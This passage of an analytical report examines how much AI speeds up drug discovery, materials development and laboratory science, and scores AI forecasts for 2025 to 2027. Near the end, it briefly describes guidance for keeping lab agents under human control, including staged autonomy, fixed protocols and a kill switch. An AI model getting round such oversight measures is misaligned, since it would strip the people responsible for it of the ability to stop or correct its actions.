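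Recursion looks for new targets by comparing images of healthy and diseased cells. Its cancer drug REC-1245 makes cells destroy RBM39, a protein involved in processing RNA. Recursion (2024) reports that it went from identifying the target to IND-enabling studies in under 18 months and made about 200 compounds. Recursion (2026) calls this more than twice as fast as the industry average, which is consistent with the 42-month baseline.

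These are the company's own figures, and they depend on the starting point. According to pharmaphorum's *Company Profile*, Recursion's scientists linked RBM39 to the repair of DNA damage in 2021. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the trial application in October 2024, and the company announced the first patient that December. The 18 months that Recursion advertises therefore leave out at least 15 months between the finding and the clearance. Some of those months went into the IND-enabling studies, which every drug needs.

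The industry average is also a less reliable baseline than it looks, because it presumably includes projects that stalled while a company waited for money or changed its priorities. A fair comparison would match projects with similar targets and include the AI projects that never produced a drug candidate.

Recursion's averages also show that fewer experiments don't mean proportionally less time. In Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*, the company's head says it makes about 330 compounds for each one that reaches the clinic, while the industry makes between 2,500 and almost 5,000, or 8 to 15 times as many. But by GeneOnline's figures, Recursion reaches a candidate in 17 months instead of 42, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Chemists make compounds in batches, and each batch still needs tests in cells or animals.

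By May 2026, 16 patients had taken REC-1245 without any side effect severe enough to limit the dose. Whether it shrinks tumours is still unknown.

### A fast start that led nowhere

The British company Exscientia designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma. According to IntuitionLabs, the exploratory research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry norm of about 4.5 years. The drug entered trials in January 2020, and many people called it the first AI-designed drug to do so. Sumitomo dropped it two years later because it did not meet the study's criteria.

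| | Rentosertib | REC-1245 | DSP-1181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported time for the early work | About 18 months | Under 18 months | Under 12 months |
| Baseline | 4 to 5 years | 42 months | 4.5 years |
| First trial in people | 2021 | December 2024 | January 2020 |
| Late 2026 | Phase 3 | Phase 1/2 | Abandoned in 2022 |

The fastest of these projects produced no drug, so the three and a half years it saved did little for patients. About 92% of all drugs that enter phase 1 fail, so one failure is weak evidence against AI. Exscientia's chief executive pointed out that his company had only designed the molecule, while Sumitomo made the clinical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* adds that companies often drop drugs for commercial reasons as well as medical ones.

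The reported times also leave out the years that companies spend building their software and laboratories. A 2026 conference abstract cited by IntuitionLabs found that 63 companies with AI-enabled drugs took a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first phase 1 trial. Later projects can reuse the same software and laboratories.

### How often AI-derived drugs succeed

The most cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, researchers at the Boston Consulting Group. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the sample sizes, from which one can calculate how uncertain the rates are:

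| Phase | AI-derived drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Industry benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |
| 3 | No results in this sample | – | – |

The phase 1 result looks better than the industry's, but the phase 2 result, four successes from ten drugs, could be better, worse or the same. Jayatunga and colleagues compared that 40% with a historical average of about 40% and saw no difference. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports it as an improvement on an average of 29%. The choice of benchmark hardly matters with so few drugs, because even if the true rate were 29%, at least four of ten would succeed about a third of the time.

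This may be because the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and stays in the body long enough, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI may have become good at designing molecules without getting much better at picking targets. BEN-2293, an eczema treatment whose target came from BenevolentAI's software, fits this pattern. It was safe in a trial of 91 adults but relieved neither itching nor inflammation.

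Bender and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, summarised in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. They argue that most AI-derived drugs act on well-known biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so, conventional drugs of the same kind would also do well in phase 1, and the industry average is the wrong baseline. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from their own announcements.

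More data will come, but slowly. By December 2025, 117 AI-enabled drugs were in trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2, according to the abstract that IntuitionLabs cites. A drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it, so these counts can't be used to update the rates in the table. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

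### Why the success rate matters more than speed

Suppose a company starts 12 projects a year, all of which reach phase 1. On average, the number of drugs it has won approval for by year *T* is

approvals = projects per year × chance of approval × (*T* − project length)

With the typical figures, 12 projects a year yield about one approval a year, starting after 12.8 years. The table compares faster laboratory work with better results in phase 2:

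| Change | Approvals begin | Approvals by year 20 | Approvals by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 12.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| Preclinical time halves | Year 10.5 | 9.2 | 18.9 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 28.9% to 40% | Year 12.8 | 9.7 | 23.1 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 57.8% | Year 12.8 | 14.0 | 33.4 |

Halving the preclinical time brings every drug forward by more than two years, which could matter enormously to someone who is ill now, but it adds only about two drugs in total. Doubling the phase 2 success rate doubles the number of drugs the company produces for as long as it operates, and in year 15 the total passes what the faster laboratory would have produced.

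A laboratory that works twice as fast could also start twice as many projects. If it started 24 a year, the company would have about 38 approvals by year 30, more than in any row of the table. But it would also have to pay for twice as many trials, most of which would fail. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases of trials cost $671 million for cancer drugs, including failures and the cost of capital. Few companies could afford to double that spending.

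To raise the phase 2 success rate, researchers mainly need better evidence that a target matters in people, and fast laboratories can help provide it.

### Whether trials can get shorter too

All these calculations keep the trials at 8.3 years. People who expect AI to shorten them often start with patient selection. Recursion, for instance, searched data on cancer patients for features that predict a response to REC-1245. It found a strong effect in models of tumours with a particular fault in DNA repair, and used that result to help choose patients.

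This can shrink a trial considerably. The number of patients needed is proportional to

1 / (average effect)<sup>2</sup>

so doubling the average effect cuts the number to a quarter. Imagine a trial that needs 320 patients, recruits 20 a month and treats each for a year. It takes 16 + 12 = 28 months. Now suppose that only half of the patients can benefit and that AI can recognise them in advance. The average effect doubles and 80 patients are enough, but only ten suitable ones turn up each month. The trial takes 8 + 12 = 20 months. A quarter of the patients therefore saves less than a third of the time, because nobody can shorten the year of treatment by choosing different people. Regulators may also insist on a larger trial to detect rare side effects.

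Faster recruitment would also help. In the imaginary trial, recruiting twice as fast would save eight months. Recursion has built a model that searches a database of 300 million patients for the hospitals most likely to find suitable participants, but the company has not published a comparison showing that its own trials fill up sooner.

Researchers can shorten the year of treatment only if they measure something that changes earlier. This measure, called a surrogate endpoint, stands in for the outcome that patients care about, much as Ada's pseudomobility stood in for the performance of a complete device. IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, sees growing acceptance of surrogates for cancer, such as the few tumour cells that remain after treatment. But it also notes that companies are testing cancer drugs at earlier stages of the disease, which can lengthen trials because it may take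 years for enough patients to relapse.

Recursion's REC-4881 is a drug for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which hundreds of growths in the bowel can turn into cancer. Waiting to see who gets cancer would take many years, so Recursion measured the growths instead. After 13 weeks, their total burden had fallen by a median of 43% in 12 patients, though the study had no placebo group. Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, reports that the FDA agreed in November 2026 to a phase 3 trial with a new endpoint based on these growths. Using this endpoint probably saves years, but it would also do so for a drug found without AI. The trial won't start until the second half of 2027, at least seven months after the agreement.

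Regulators and companies can take much less than 8.3 years when they have to. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccines went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in under a year. Companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and so many people caught the virus that the trials needed only months to count enough cases. But a trial for a slowly progressing lung disease would still have to wait for the placebo group's lungs to get worse, and few drugs attract that much public money.

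### From a good sample to a usable material

A new material needs no clinical trials, but a good laboratory sample is still far from a product. Ada's makers put the time to develop a commercial clean-energy material at a decade or more. The five-week catalyst search saved about a tenth of that, or 55 weeks by its team's estimate.

After the search, engineers have to work out how to make tonnes instead of grams, a step called scale-up. A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface, so each litre has a tenth of the area to lose heat through. A reaction that stays cool in a flask may overheat in a factory and give a different product. Engineers therefore have to optimise the recipe again at each size, with larger and more expensive batches. An optimiser can reduce the number of batches needed, but a robot built for vials can't make batches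 this large.

Durability is the equivalent of the year of treatment. Nobody can wait 25 years to find out whether a solar panel lasts that long, so manufacturers speed up its ageing with heat. If a single chemical reaction causes the damage, it happens faster by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)]

where *E* is the energy barrier of the reaction, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are absolute. A common test keeps panels in damp air at 85 °C for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Looking at temperature alone, with a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, these six weeks correspond to about 11 years at 25 °C. With a barrier of 0.5, they correspond to only three. The team has to measure the barrier for its own material, which takes more tests at several temperatures. Raising the temperature further saves time only until the heat causes damage that would never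 occur in normal use.

Finally, customers qualify the material by testing it in their own products and checking that every batch is the same. Suppose the search takes one year, scale-up three, and durability tests and qualification another three. A laboratory that searches ten times as fast shortens the project from seven years to 6.1, a saving of 13%. The team can save more time by starting durability tests on laboratory samples while engineers are still working on scale-up, but it must repeat the tests if the factory's material differs.

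## Forecasts for 2025 to 2027 and how they have fared

The best-known forecasts for 2025 to 2027 are mostly about what AI systems will be able to do, with little about how long research will take. To score them, one must first restate each as an event that either happens by a certain date or doesn't. A materials project that began in 2025 and takes six years will end in 2031, too late to test a forecast about 2027.

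### What the forecasters wrote

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) on 10 June 2025. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems "that can figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring "robots that can do tasks in the real world".

Five months later, OpenAI made a more modest forecast for 2026 in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), expecting "very small discoveries". It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but added that it could be wrong. That autumn it also announced a goal for AI research in particular. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take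 a skilled researcher a few days.

Dario Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to control laboratory equipment through a computer. He expects biology to speed up tenfold only once such a system exists, so nobody can judge that forecast before the early 2030s.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several co-authors, describes the following years through a story about a fictional AI company. Its mid-2025 agents are impressive in selected examples but "in practice unreliable". A story like this is hard to score. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team had to fill in details it considered unlikely, and he recalls giving one of them a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Even if ten independent details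 each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance of all ten being right would be only about 11%.

The table scores work on computers, including mathematics, separately from work that needs physical experiments:

| Forecast | Event to look for | On computers | In physical experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: novel insights in 2026 | A system comes up with something that specialists accept as new | Met | Met, for modest insights |
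| Altman: robots in 2027 | A robot does useful work at a bench it has not seen before | Does not apply | Not yet due |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026 | A minor new result | Met | Met |
| OpenAI: more significant discoveries from 2028 | A result that changes what other researchers work on | Met early, in mathematics | Not yet due |
| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under direction | Met | Outside the forecast |
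| Amodei: powerful AI as early as 2026 | Better than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields | Undecided | Undecided |
| *AI 2027*: unreliable agents in mid-2025 | Companies use agents that often fail | Met | Outside the forecast |

### Why the laboratory scores are more debatable

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, without any laboratory work. Computers can check many of the proofs step by step. These results go far beyond the forecast of "very small discoveries".

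The best candidates for new insights from the laboratory are more modest. Robin proposed an eye-disease treatment that nobody had suggested before, and the Chalmers yeast system found that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast. These count as new insights if combining known facts in a new way is enough. They are weaker evidence of a leap in 2026 than their dates suggest, because the agents in the yeast study ran on GPT-4o, which was a year old when Altman made his forecast. Part of the delay between a capable model and a laboratory result is the time the laboratory work takes.

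Altman's forecast of "robots that can do tasks in the real world" described something that had existed long before he wrote, since Ada was already making and testing films in 2019. The forecast is only interesting if he meant robots that can take on unfamiliar tasks, which is the interpretation used in the table. The robot arm that opened an incubator in one laboratory failed in another, which suggests that such robots are still some way off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, calls the forecast bold, "modulo the 'may'". Because Altman wrote only that this may happen, the forecast can't turn out wrong.

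OpenAI used its own measurements to judge whether it had met its goal for the research intern. The goal allowed for human direction, and people still provide a lot of it. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

A much more precise forecast about hands-on work was wrong. The team that ran the trial with 153 novices had expected far more of them to complete the core tasks than did, both with and without AI. It underestimated how hard the tasks were for everyone and probably overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help.

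### The Genesis Mission's deadlines

The US government has set some deadlines that are easier to check. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days to review which federal laboratories could run robotic experiments directed by AI, and 270 days to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of a shared computing and research platform on at least one national challenge.

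| Deadline | Task | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories | Undecided; the order did not require publication |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform | Attempt made on 22 July; whether the platform was working is debatable |
| About 2035 | Double scientific productivity and impact | Not yet due, and no agreed measure |

The demonstration was a pre-recorded video shown at a Washington summit after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a single sign-on, a choice of AI models, simulation agents and access to laboratories' data, but no robotic laboratory. The 278 newly funded teams were still waiting for access, and one laboratory director looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". The video arguably satisfies an order to "seek" a demonstration, but it gives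 little evidence about physical experiments.

The robotics work started later. On 8 October 2026, the department announced four robotics and automation projects, all led by national laboratories (Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026)). The mission also has a challenge devoted to autonomous laboratories, but the Department of Energy's *Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories* gives it no deadline or numerical target. One of its examples is BacterAI, a platform for studying how microbes grow, which issues new experiments in minutes rather than days but shortens only the design step.

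Some of the mission's other goals do have numbers. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, lists power grid decisions that are "up to 20–100 times faster". This target concerns planning, probably because most planning is done on computers.

The overall aim is to double American scientific productivity and impact within a decade, which requires growth of about 7.2% a year, or 15% after two years. The target would be rather easy if the department simply counted papers, since the world's yearly output of papers doubled about every 13 years between 1900 and 2015, mostly without AI. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, suggested a different measure in June. He put the creation of AI models for science first among the results by which to grade progress, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). A good model may help research,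 but building one doesn't show that research got faster.

*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026), the department's anniversary account, leads with 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, and a first supercomputer. These figures measure inputs to the mission. Some of the money may have come at the expense of other research, though Gil disputes reports of this, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If so, faster progress on Genesis projects could hide slower progress elsewhere.

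*National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of July slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, contains a more demanding test: what ten-year problem could 200 people solve in two years with unlimited AI and robotic laboratories? That would be a fivefold reduction in calendar time, the quantity that matters most here. The slides also include a warning to applicants against grand promises without baseline measurements. Those measurements would make a later comparison possible. But a team that received its money in July 2026 has until July 2028, so this test can't be scored by the end of 2027 unless a team finishes early.

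### What counts as an end-to-end autonomous discovery

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote that there was no verified case of an agent autonomously making a "genuinely novel discovery" and validating it with its own experiments, end to end. Their criterion is a useful standard for autonomous science.

The systems that reason most independently, such as Robin, leave the physical experiments to people. A-Lab does its own synthesis, but its makers have withdrawn the claim that its compounds were new to science. Other systems complete the whole research cycle without people, but their experiments run only on computers.

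The Chalmers team announced its results on 30 September, two months after this statement. The university's press release speaks of discoveries "with minimal human intervention". The statement contains seven conditions, and the yeast system meets some of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Chalmers yeast system |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Software that plans and acts | Yes, as a combination of programs |
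| Autonomously | People do none of the steps in between | No; they reviewed plans, prepared solutions, and moved some plates and files |
| Makes the discovery | The idea comes from the system | Yes; a logic program and a statistical model generated the hypotheses |
| Genuinely novel | New to science, and not just to the system | Yes, as far as the team knows |
| Validates it by experiment | A physical test that the idea could have failed | Yes for arginine's effect on growth; no for the mechanism |
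| End to end | One loop from question to interpreted result | Partly; people chose the field and supplied the knowledge |
| Verified | Someone else has confirmed the result | Partly; the study is in a journal, but a repeat in another laboratory would be stronger |

The statement therefore still holds on a strict reading. If people are allowed to do the physical work for the system, the link between arginine and caffeine is probably the best counterexample from recent systems that use language models. The researchers don't claim full autonomy. In Wik's press release, two of them stress that such systems will "for now" augment scientists and that people must still set research priorities.

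Adam, an older system, may be a stronger counterexample. King, who led the Chalmers study and also worked on Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. Its makers also checked three of its results by hand. If "agent" covers any software that plans and acts, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues have to explain why Adam doesn't qualify. They may mean only agents built on language models, but then their statement is much narrower than it sounds.

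Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined 24 research systems, most of which work only on computers. Nine ran a closed loop. Seven of these loops only repeated computations mechanically, and the makers' claim for an eighth had not been independently checked. Only the ninth, CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents, had externally validated results. The sample is too small and includes too few physical laboratories to show how common such loops are in wet labs.

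Adam also shows why an experiment by the system itself isn't enough. Its tests supported its hypothesis about glutaminase, but the hypothesis was wrong. "Verified" is therefore probably the most important word in the statement.

Whether the other conditions matter depends on the question. Who carries the plates doesn't affect whether a machine can have a good scientific idea, but it greatly affects how long the research takes, because the loop stops whenever nobody is there to move them. A laboratory could come much closer to the strict standard by automating the carrying, without improving its ideas, while a team whose people do all the bench work could make a far more important discovery and not count at all.

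### The case for rapid compression

Those who expect research times to shrink sharply by the end of 2027 can cite how forecasts have fared so far. Significant discoveries in mathematics came about two years before the date by which OpenAI was confident they would, so its forecast may be too cautious for laboratory work as well. King thinks progress towards a similar goal, AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, is "ahead of schedule".

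He also argues that machines can already do each component of science and that the remaining problem is to connect them. If he is right, rapid progress is plausible, because much of the work of connecting them is writing and debugging software, which AI agents do well. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below researchers' working time before June 2026, but by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a person. Running time doesn't measure output, but a similar change in laboratory engineering could cut a year of set-up to weeks. An agent has already built a digital twin of an unfamiliar chemistry machine in about 90 minutes.

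The models doing this work may also improve faster and faster. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, responds to the objection that a chip shortage will slow AI down. He attributes about half of AI's growth since 2020 to better algorithms, which AI researchers could keep improving even with a fixed number of chips. Altman adds that robots might eventually run the mines, trucks and factories needed to build more robots. Any shortage of laboratory robots would then be temporary, but robots are very unlikely to be running this whole supply chain by 2027.

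### The case for gradual gains

As Alexander acknowledges, sceptics point out that even in AI research, where conditions are unusually favourable, researchers must run experiments to learn which algorithms work, and these experiments need chips. OpenAI, which has every reason to be optimistic, expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A wet lab has all these problems and must also wait for cells and furnaces, which faster software doesn't speed up.

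More ideas also require more checking. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write, "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is." They cite a study of agents in everyday use at companies, which found that most ran for only a handful of steps before a person intervened. Newer models can surely run for longer. But the slides from Livermore, which call for ten years of progress in two, also advise builders to raise an agent's autonomy only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. They put work with physical instruments in the highest of four risk levels, where agents should follow fixed protocols and people should have a kill switch. Laboratories that take this advice will hand over control slowly, even if the agents could do more.

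Only about 13 months remain until the end of 2027. A drug that enters its first trial now will still be in trials then, and a new solar-cell material will still be in durability tests. So any large compression visible by that date will have to be in the early stages of research.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The disagreement is sharpest over four things that laboratories could measure during 2027. The expectations in the table are inferred from the arguments on each side:

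| Observation | Rapid compression | Gradual gains |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set up a new kind of experiment | Weeks | Months to a year |
| Time a laboratory can do varied work without help | Days | Hours |
| Length of a round | Falls, because AI finds substitutes for slow tests | Stays close to the waiting time |
| Time from first idea to a repeat by another laboratory | Falls about as fast as the time to the first announcement | Hardly changes, while unconfirmed results pile up |

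Set-up time would probably give the earliest answer. A team could assign the same new experiment to an agent and to engineers, and compare their set-up times within months. If the agent needs a week and the engineers need most of a year, the optimists will have good evidence on the largest delay that software can remove. The time until a result is independently repeated takes longer to measure, but announcing results early, as A-Lab did, does less to improve it.
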